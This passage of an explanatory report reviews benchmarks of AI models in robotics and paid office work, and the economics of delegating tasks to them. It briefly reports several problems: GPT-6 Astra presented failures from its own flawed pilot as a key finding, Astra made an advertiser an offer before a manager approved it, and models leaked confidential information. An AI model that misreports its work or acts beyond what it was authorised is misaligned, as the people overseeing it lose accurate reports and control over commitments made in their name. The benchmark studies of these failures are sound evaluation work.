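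Robotics has taken up some of LeCun's ideas without giving up the transformer. Fine, fast movements don't divide neatly into tokens, as LeCun would expect, so Physical Intelligence's π0 adds a second, smaller transformer that refines random numbers into a smooth burst of movement. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) lists π0's successor, π0.5, among the transformer-based models, along with DreamZero, a world-action model that predicts upcoming video as well as movements.

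A developer can also connect a general language model to a robot and let it look through the camera and write code. How well this works depends on what the model controls. In tests that predate GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller trained for the robot. Toropov later tested Astra on a real two-armed robot. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at a hard object-selection test when it chose movements from what it saw, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Its success rate was only 25% on an easier test in which it had to choose from ready-made movements described in text.

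### Simulations, real robots and factory trials

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model could practise a task five times, then began every scored attempt with only the notes and code it had written. The rooms, lighting and details changed each time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

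Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano, got every sum right on an abacus and fitted every part on a conveyor. These three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts at the others. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no robot finished with any laundry in the washing machine. This fits LeCun's view fairly well, since the models did best where the hard part was working out the answer and worst with soft or awkwardly shaped objects.

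Another simulation, RoboColiseum, showed a similar split. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four general models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it badly. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model apparently had the necessary control but lacked the common sense to choose the right grip. LeCun says text fails to teach this kind of common sense.

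Progress in simulation has been fast. On RoboDojo Sim, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran this test itself, and the comparison doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about a week after Fable 5.2.

Results on real robots are lower when the tasks are hard. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, the version with physical robots. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. Both figures appear to include failed attempts, because Playground calculates that a model with the same speed and cost per attempt that succeeded nine times in ten would need only about 3 minutes and $12 per finished task.

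Google DeepMind's results vary just as much from task to task. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the July 2026 model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag, and only 36% of attempts to screw a bulb in. Unscrewing takes less precision because the bulb is already lined up with the thread.

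*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version in November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, and its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier models, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). If these increases are relative, even the largest would only raise a 36% success rate to 72%.

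The same model did much better on car parts. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers with 96% success. One Gemini model tracked progress while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or how fast the line was moving, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If 96% is the rate per bracket, a robot that packs ten brackets gets them all right only 66% of the time.

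| What the robot did | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tasks (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Simulation | 61% |
| RoboDojo Sim (Claude Fable 5.2) | Simulation, run by the developer | 64.9% |
| Hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks (best language model) | Real robots, benchmark | About 10% |
| Sorting metal brackets (Gemini Robotics 2.5) | Real production lines, proof of concept | 96% |

The best result is for the narrowest job. A factory can keep the lighting, the bins and the list of parts the same, whereas a cleaner or a carer works in a different room every hour. Public demonstrations are even less informative about paid work. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The fifth version was impressive, but one painting isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

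Some humanoid robots already do regular paid work. Agility Robotics said in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. This shows that robots can do some paid physical work, but moving containers is one repetitive task, so it is little evidence of whether they can do most physical jobs.

### The shortage of robot data

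Language models could learn from the internet, but nobody had been recording the forces and joint positions involved in housework. Developers usually collect such data by having a person steer a robot through a task. Fifty people spent a year collecting DROID, a well-known public dataset from 2024 that contains about 350 hours of recordings. YouTube has roughly seven million times as much video. Recordings from one robot may also be of limited use for a robot with different hands.

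Developers work around this by starting with a network already trained on other data, such as web text and pictures for RT-2 and internet video for V-JEPA 2. Google uses Gemini 4 Argon to turn real situations into simulated training data, according to Gasgoo. General language models can avoid much of the problem when they are used, since those that Artificial Analysis tested had only five practice attempts at each task. None of these methods obviously supplies a sense of touch, which may be one reason laundry remains hard.

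Some evidence suggests that robot skill improves predictably with data. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and found that a robot's success in new places followed roughly a power law in the number of different environments and objects it had trained on. Extra demonstrations with the same objects helped much less. For two tasks, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to reach about 90% success in new environments. This is encouraging for individual tasks, but paid physical work includes thousands of different tasks.

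Generalist, a robotics company, reported a power law for larger models in November 2025. It said it had 270,000 hours of real-world recordings and was adding 10,000 hours a week, so more money may partly relieve the shortage of such data. But the power law describes how closely a model predicts the recorded movements, and estimating how many jobs a robot could finish from that is as hard as estimating it for a language model from its loss.

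Playground's index of robot benchmarks shows how fast the leading models are improving, but it plots results against dates, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from new methods. On the index, the best model's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. Most of the recent jump came from Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days apart, so the faster rate is based on very few models. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

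Playground's comparison of robotics with coding is more relevant to scaling. A language model controls a robot by writing code, so better coding should make it better at robotics, and the two rankings mostly agree among 21 models. But from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, coding improved only a little while the robot rating rose by 317 points, or about sixfold in odds. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, coding improved far more, but the robot rating rose by just 70 points, or about 1.5-fold in odds. Playground believes some laboratories have started training their models specifically for robots, although its public results can't confirm this. If so, language models can become good at physical work while remaining transformers, but making them better at everything else won't be enough.

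## Results on tests of paid and office work

Researchers can test models on office work more directly than on physical work. They give a model the instructions and files that a paid worker received, then compare its result with the worker's. Scores range from near zero to clearly better than professionals, depending on which tasks the researchers chose and how they judged the results.

### Freelance projects

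The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to showing whether a client would pay for a model's work. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's result. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Half took the professional at least 11.5 hours, and the most expensive cost more than $10,000.

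Three people compare each piece of AI work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether it succeeds. The AI's work succeeds if it meets the brief as well as the professional's does, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds. Mazeika and colleagues chose an overall judgement instead of a checklist because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

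In October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Judges found that almost half of the AI work they reviewed was poor and more than a third was incomplete. Some videos ran for seconds when the client wanted minutes. The successes were mostly audio, images, written reports and simple interactive charts.

Rates have risen quickly since then. The July 2026 figures below come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that developed the index with Scale AI. The November figures come from Anthropic.

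| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's success rate as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Fable 5 succeeded on 35 of them (16.1%) and would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining ones. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes in 240, so the evaluators probably finished the remaining projects.

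Fable 5.2's rate equals 99 of the 240 projects. With a sample that size, chance could move the rate by about six percentage points either way. The increase from Fable 5.1's 17.9% is much too large to be due to chance.

The increase since October 2025 isn't all due to better models. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists a limit of $30 per project for the original tests. By July, the evaluators allowed at least $50 and up to 24 hours, and gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. They also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results. The broad reading of "alone" allows such a critic, but a comparison of Manus with Fable 5.2 measures the surrounding software as well as the network.

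Counting projects also ignores how much each was worth. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but professionals had charged only $1,720 for those, or 1.2% of the almost $144,000 for the whole set. As in the toy economy, counting pay instead of tasks changes the score, here cutting it roughly in half.

RLI leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, so a perfect score would not show that a model could tutor or manage projects. It also leaves out back-end programming, which judges could not easily inspect on the test's website. Models are good at programming, so this omission probably lowers their scores. No second freelancer attempted the same projects, so nobody knows what automation rate a person would get. A typical professional might also fail to match some of the samples, because freelancers presumably sold ones they were proud of.

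### Why people still do the judging

Judges on RLI agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost everything failed in the first round. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. It is more reassuring that Mazeika and colleagues audited all the work that judges had marked as successful. They expect agreement to fall as AI work gets more complex.

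Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. It inspected the AI's files and the professional's, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about the same share of four older models' work as human judges had. They then used it to judge two newer models' work.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
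|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by 2.9 times and Opus 4.8's by 2.3 times. Even if it accepted everything that people accepted, it must also have accepted about one in eight of GPT-5.5's failed projects. In that case, nearly two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 work it approved was unacceptable. A small error rate inflates the success rate this much because failures far outnumber successes. An unreliable grader can ruin RL on hard contracts for the same reason.

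One of the projects shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right application and inspect its geometry to notice this. AI judges are weak at operating such software, as are the AI systems they grade.

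The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order. A developer can therefore use an AI judge to check whether a new version has improved, but not to measure how much work it can do. Scores from AI judges are less trustworthy when new models produce work that looks better than it is.

### Longer projects and METR's time horizons

The Center for AI Safety also grouped the projects by how long each had taken the professional who did it. Models did no worse on long projects than on short ones, and perhaps slightly better. They could finish in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours, but they failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game.

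If small errors accumulated as LeCun describes, longer projects should have failed more often. The flat result suggests that many failures come from a skill the model lacks, which would make it fail short projects too. Human hours are only a rough guide to the number of steps a model takes, so the result doesn't rule out compounding errors within a single type of work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* assumes that models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, and finds this in software. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed them. It then fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time the person needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. GPT-5's was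 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the model works, since a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

The two findings are compatible if time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 hours for making charts and one minute for transcribing music. It would probably succeed at a 20-hour chart project and fail at a one-hour transcription. A test that mixed both kinds of project would show little connection between length and success, even though longer projects were harder within each kind. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

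METR (2026) reports that the longest horizon among leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Its test now has too few long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and it considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable. Its data therefore can't show how far the newest models have advanced.

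METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a full day's work. The tasks have clear goals that a program can check, and they require no knowledge of a particular company. The people timed on them were like new contractors. An employee who already knew the code would often be faster, so a model that matches the contractor may still be less useful than the employee.

### Partial scores on one employer's work

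Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Staff mark the results with a rubric that lists what they would expect from a colleague. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met 100% of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October 2026.

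A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. Two Claude models met the contractor standard, which Epoch treats as lower than the employee standard, at analysing a data centre.

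An 82% score does not mean that Fable 5.2 can take over 82% of the work, because the requirements it missed may be the ones that matter most. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the tested models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Even if it had met every requirement for clear writing and tidy charts, its conclusion would still have been wrong.

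Even if all requirements matter equally, a model that meets most of them may rarely produce a report that meets them all. Suppose a report has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each. It would meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65%, it would do so about once in 74 reports. Failures tend to cluster in the same reports, so the real shares would be somewhat higher. But a reviewer who doesn't know which requirements the model missed has to check them all.

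No model passed a single task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops every task that models master, models will always fail the tasks that remain. Epoch's results are therefore good evidence that models still can't do important parts of its work, but they don't reliably show how much of the work those parts make up.

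Epoch is also an unusual employer, because its researchers choose questions, judge weak evidence and decide which finding matters. In the November round, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main result. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is consistent with the problems with the AI judge on RLI. A company that mostly processes invoices could probably automate a larger share of its work.

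### Comparisons on reports and presentations

Models have scored much higher on OpenAI's GDPval. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). OpenAI has released 220 of them. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with another professional's and choose the better one, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*. In one task, investment bankers judged overviews of the competitors in the last-mile delivery industry.

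The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. GPT-5 scored 38.8% in the first results, earlier in 2025. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking had reached 70.9% and GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1%, according to Aigazine. Because ties count, a model that was only as good as the professionals could still score above 50%. For example, it would score 60% if judges called 20% of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly. Both GPT-5.2 models scored well above that, so they probably did better on average than the professionals on these tasks.

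Yet on RLI, Scale AI lists GPT-5.2 at only 2.5%. The type of work explains much of the gap, which is too large to be explained by the different model settings used in the two tests. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models produce well, while many RLI projects need video, 3D models or technical drawings. In Mazeika and colleagues' view, GDPval tests tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Both results can be correct, and neither gives a rate for paid work as a whole.

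GDPval's judges decide which of two documents is better, whereas RLI's judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. A judge comparing two contracts can prefer the model's because it is clearer and more complete, even if one wrong clause makes it dangerous to sign. A comparison may also miss what a worker would do before writing, such as asking the client what the document is for.

Newer models are often scored on GDPval-AA, an adapted version of GDPval that ranks models against one another. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Sol's work should win about 56% of comparisons between them. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less work on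 each document. Astra scored far higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, so progress at learning unfamiliar games didn't carry over to GDPval-AA.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They think a test of leading models should cover the fields where those models will matter most, so their 206 tasks come from fields such as chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. This approach is sensible for deciding which model to buy for difficult work, but less useful for judging whether AI can do most paid work, because a model could excel at chip design and still be unable to run a property office.

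### Professional work that a script can check

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 specialists for projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The test has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. A program compares the model's files with the specialist's, for example by measuring the distance between two 3D surfaces. The test avoids human judges and, where possible, AI ones. In many tasks, the work must also meet a condition to earn any points. For example, a cutting path must never make the tool hit the machine.

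The best system in the June 2026 paper, GPT-5.5 working in OpenAI's Codex, earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. Claude Fable 5, working in Claude Code, earned them on 22.0%. GPT-5.5's results on the three groups of tasks were:

| Group of tasks | Average score | Full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term, the easiest | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum, covering all 55 fields | 36.0% | 22.7% |
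| Last-Exam, the hardest | 11.2% | 0% |

As with Epoch's results, the average score greatly overstates how close the models are to finishing the work. On the easiest group, GPT-5.5 earned almost two-thirds of the points but completed fewer than two-fifths of the tasks.

When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 working in Claude Code, about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that models lacked specialist knowledge more than the ability to carry out steps. Models also tended to write a quick script when the task required professional software with windows and menus. This weakness may be shrinking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

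Grading by script makes the results repeatable but limits which tasks can be included. Sun and colleagues reject a task such as "design a role-playing game with monsters" because it has no single correct result. They accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. Human game designers are usually paid for the more open-ended kind of work. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that a program can check, so developers may be able to raise these scores faster than they improve models' performance on the rest of a professional's work.

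### Workdays with simulated colleagues

All of these tests give a model a defined task, but an employee also has to deal with colleagues, changing requests and limits on what they may decide. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model handles these by giving it a job for one day in a simulated company, where other language models play its colleagues and write to it by email and chat. The benchmark has 100 such days across 60 occupations, and the technical work is deliberately easy. A model passes a day only if it meets all of that day's specific checks on what it must and must not do.

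In one test day, the model acts as a television programming director who has to move a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra updated the listings and informed everyone correctly, but in two of three attempts it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those attempts, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, passed 68.2% of days on a single attempt. Over three attempts, it passed 84.0% of days at least once but only 50.0% all three times. If every day had been equally hard, it would have passed only 32% of them all three times. So Astra handles some days reliably and repeatedly fails others, and an employer who knew which days it handles reliably could already delegate those.

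Across all the models, the pass rate depended heavily on what a check required.

| Type of check | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Technical work | 92.8% |
| Dealing with others, apart from discretion | 76.3% |
| Keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly | 61.3% |

When models reasoned for longer, they failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often. Models with higher general capability did better on most checks, and the correlation between capability and pass rate was 0.87. For keeping information confidential, the correlation was only 0.30. This weaker correlation counts against the idea that more scale will improve every part of a job, but it rests on just 36 checks, and the three strongest systems still leaked confidential information less often than the three weakest.

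An AI judge grades each day using the list of checks and quotes evidence for each verdict. It agreed with human reviewers on 97.8% of checks. When Barres and colleagues took the list away and asked five models whether an agent had handled the day well, four of the five missed more than half of the failed days. Some described the unapproved advertising offer and called it correct. Models can apply a standard that people have written down, but they are much worse at coming up with one themselves.

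The researchers kept only days that at least one of four leading models had failed at least once. Ordinary office work would include many days that no model fails, so the pass rate for everyday work is probably higher. But the simulated colleagues may be more patient than real ones.

ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which duties change and the model has to follow company rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The simulated coworkers' lines are written in advance, according to Barres and colleagues.

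### Professionals, ordinary adults and the two thresholds

Most of these tests apply the professional standard, which lies between the two thresholds.

| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Work as good as a paid freelancer's | 41.3% of projects (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Epoch's own tasks | All that Epoch expects of an employee | No tasks (six models) |
| GDPval | Winning or tying against a professional | 74.1% of comparisons (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
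| Agents' Last Exam | Full marks against a specialist's finished work | 24.0% of public tasks (GPT-5.5) |
| CoworkerBench | Meeting every check in a workday | 68.2% of days (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ORGWorld | Completing a workday within company rules | 69.6% of days (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| METR's time horizons | An even chance on a software task, by the time a skilled contractor needs | Unreliable above 16 hours |

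A model's floor plan may be worse than an architect's but still better than one by the average adult, who has never drawn one. The rates in the table therefore understate how much of the same work models do better than the average person.

Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of RLI projects, but the share on which it would beat the average adult could be much higher. That share would be more than half if just 15% of its failed projects were still better than the average adult's attempt. This seems very likely for animation and 3D design, which most people have never learned. If "most" means eight in ten, about two-thirds of the failed projects would have to be better, which is plausible but harder to assume. Either way, the result would apply only to the kinds of freelance work that RLI includes.

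None of these tests includes a group of ordinary adults, so the comparison with the average person remains an estimate. The nearest substitute is in CoworkerBench, where 54 professionals spent simulated days at companies they didn't know. Those working alone met 39.6% of the checks and passed only 6.2% of days. The conditions favoured the models, because the professionals' clock ran eight times faster than real time, while a model could read any amount in one turn without losing extra time. An ordinary adult with no training in the occupation would probably have done even worse under those conditions.

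The average model led these professionals by 26 percentage points on technical checks, even though the professionals had an AI assistant on about two-thirds of the days in the comparison. On discretion and fairness, it led by one point, which is too little to distinguish from no lead. The average adult is worse than a professional at drawing a floor plan, but has no particular disadvantage at keeping a secret. The lower threshold may therefore be hardest for models to pass in the parts of office work that need no qualification.

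Fable 5.2 misses the upper threshold, since it fell short of the freelancer on 141 of RLI's 240 projects. Even a perfect automation rate would not show that a model had reached that threshold, because the freelancers were experienced but not chosen as the best in the world at their trades. To test for it, researchers would have to compare models with the leading person in each field, and for most occupations there is no agreed way to identify that person.

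## From finished tasks to profitable work

A model that can finish a task may still cost more than it saves, because its user also pays for the failed attempts and has to identify them. In both AGI thresholds, "profitable" means that people pay for the tasks, not that anyone makes money by giving them to a model. A system could therefore beat the average person at most paid work without being worth using. A business compares the model with the professional it would otherwise hire, not with the average person.

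### When trying the AI first pays

Suppose a client gives a project to a model, checks the result, and hires a professional only if the result isn't good enough. On average this saves money if

success rate × price of the human work > cost of the model + cost of checking

The client pays for the model and the check every time, but avoids the professional's fee only when the model succeeds.

Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, about the average in the Remote Labor Index, while the model costs $150 to run and its work costs $60 to check. Trying the AI first costs $210, so it breaks even at a success rate of 210/600, or 35%. At Claude Fable 5.2's automation rate of 41.3%, the client avoids $248 in fees on average and saves about $38 per project. At the 15.8% that Claude Fable 5 reached in July, the client avoids $95 on average and loses about $115 per project.

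Small changes in the assumptions can turn the saving into a loss.

| Change to the example | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| The model costs $75 | 22.5% |
| The model costs $15 | 12.5% |
| Checking costs $20 | 28% |
| Checking costs $200 | 58% |
| The professional charges $500 | 42% |
| The professional charges $300 | 70% |

Even a free model would have to succeed 10% of the time to cover the cost of checking its work. Freelancers can also respond by charging less. A cut from $600 to $500 would make Fable 5.2 slightly unprofitable here.

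The calculation also assumes that the projects a model completes are worth as much as the rest. The six projects Manus completed in 2025 had cost only $287 each on average. For Fable 5.2 to break even, the projects it completes would have to be worth at least $508 on average.

However, the rule treats every failed attempt as worthless. If a professional could repair half of the failures for $300 each, Fable 5's loss of $115 would become a gain of about $11. Clients can also choose which projects to give a model. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of the projects in one fifth that clients can identify beforehand, and at 5% of the others. Its overall success rate is only 16%, but a client who uses it only for that fifth saves $150 per project. A model with a low automation rate can therefore still be profitable for a fair amount of work.

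Undetected errors can cost more than the model does. Suppose the check misses one bad result in ten, and each miss costs the client $1,000 in damage on top of the professional's fee. At Fable 5.2's success rate, about 6% of projects would contain an undetected failure, at an average cost of $59 per project, which would turn the $38 saving into a $21 loss. A lease with the wrong termination clause could cause far more than $1,000 in damage. Professionals make mistakes too, so a full comparison would count only the errors that the model adds.

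Cheaper checking can lose money for the same reason. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted roughly one in eight failed projects. If a client replaced a perfect $60 human check with a $5 AI check that missed that many, the switch would save money only if an undetected error cost less than about $750.

Some businesses already pay people to check and fix AI work. Upwork reported that hiring for quality-assurance testing rose 19% in one month in late 2025, as companies sought more confidence in their AI systems. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) relays freelancers' complaints that clients offer too little for cleaning up AI output. Both kinds of work may have grown from a small base, so the percentages don't show how much businesses spend on them.

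### What models cost

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 and $50, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Token prices are a poor guide to total cost because models use very different numbers of tokens. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra matched Fable 5 on a coding index at less than half the cost.

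Cost per task is more informative. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and other areas, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. Each task on the index cost Fable 5.2 an average of $26.54 and took it an average of 45 minutes. O'Shei thinks this makes it better suited to overnight jobs, such as going through a large set of legal documents, than to work someone is waiting for.

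These costs are comparable only within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task in September, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists $10.85, apparently because the tests had changed. Cost also depends on the effort setting. In the September results, Fable 5.1 scored 65 at its second-highest setting, which cost $2.72 per task, and 66 at its highest, which cost 38% more.

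The cost of a fixed level of ability can fall very quickly. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5 cost $22.30 per task. Within weeks, Claude Opus 5 did better for $10.41, according to The Decoder. The drop was smaller on the broader Intelligence Index, where Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 matched Fable 5 at a 26% lower cost per task. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon slightly outperformed Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% lower cost. But a client who always buys the best model may not pay less, since Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5.

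Whether the best model is worth its price depends on the cost of the human work it replaces. According to The Decoder, Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on an index of strategy and operations tasks, but cost $3.48 per task compared with $0.03. To cover the extra $3.45, Fable 5 would have to raise the success rate by 0.6 percentage points if each task replaced $600 of human work, but by 69 points if each replaced $5.

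### Why jobs are more than lists of tasks

A model that could do nine of the ten tasks in someone's job wouldn't necessarily let the employer cut nine-tenths of the job. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons why an occupation can survive when AI does many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need someone to hold accountable, or the work may require a person to be there. Lower costs can also increase demand so much that employment grows.

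The work that still needs a person limits how much a model can raise output. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and the model does nine of them while a worker does the last. If the model's work needed no checking, the worker could produce ten times as much. If checking took a tenth of the time those nine tasks used to take, the worker would spend 19% of the old time on each job and produce about five times as much. If checking took half the time those nine tasks used to take, the worker would produce less than twice as much.

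A worker who leaves tasks to a model might also lose time later because they don't know the background. An employee often has to notice that something needs doing, find out who knows about it and remember what the company promised. For instance, a property manager who knows that the landlord plans to sell in spring will check the termination clause carefully. If the model did all the earlier work, the manager might need an hour with the file before making a five-minute decision.

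Better models with better memory may solve much of this problem. Responsibility is a different problem, because a model has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. An accountant may therefore have to sign a tax return even if the model made fewer mistakes than the accountant would have. This requirement can delay automation even when the model is able to do the work.

Companies can also divide tasks differently. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) found that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and that some of these tasks become a regular part of their AI use. A marketer might start using AI to analyse sales data instead of asking an analyst. Both would keep their job titles, so employment statistics wouldn't show the change at first.

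### What the economy shows

Most organisations now use AI in some form. McKinsey found that 71% regularly used generative AI in at least one part of their business in 2024 (cited in Brookings, *Is generative AI a job killer?*). Two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 used AI, up from 40% two years before (Smith, 2026, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*). These surveys count a firm as using AI whether one employee drafts emails with it or a model handles most of its invoices.

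Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed US workers in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and called adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it.

Shallow use of AI should have only a small effect on national productivity. If 40% of workers used AI and each saved 5% of their time (both invented figures), the economy would save 2% of its working hours. Spread over two years, that is about 1% a year, which is hard to distinguish from other changes in productivity. The saved time would raise output only if people used it for more work. Individual gains can be much larger. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) describes an experienced marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients and raised their hourly rate by 20%.

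Profits are an even less direct measure of AI's ability. A design agency that saves $38 per project by using AI can keep the money, but if all its competitors save the same amount, they may cut prices to win customers, and clients will receive most of the benefit. A company can therefore get good work from AI without becoming more profitable.

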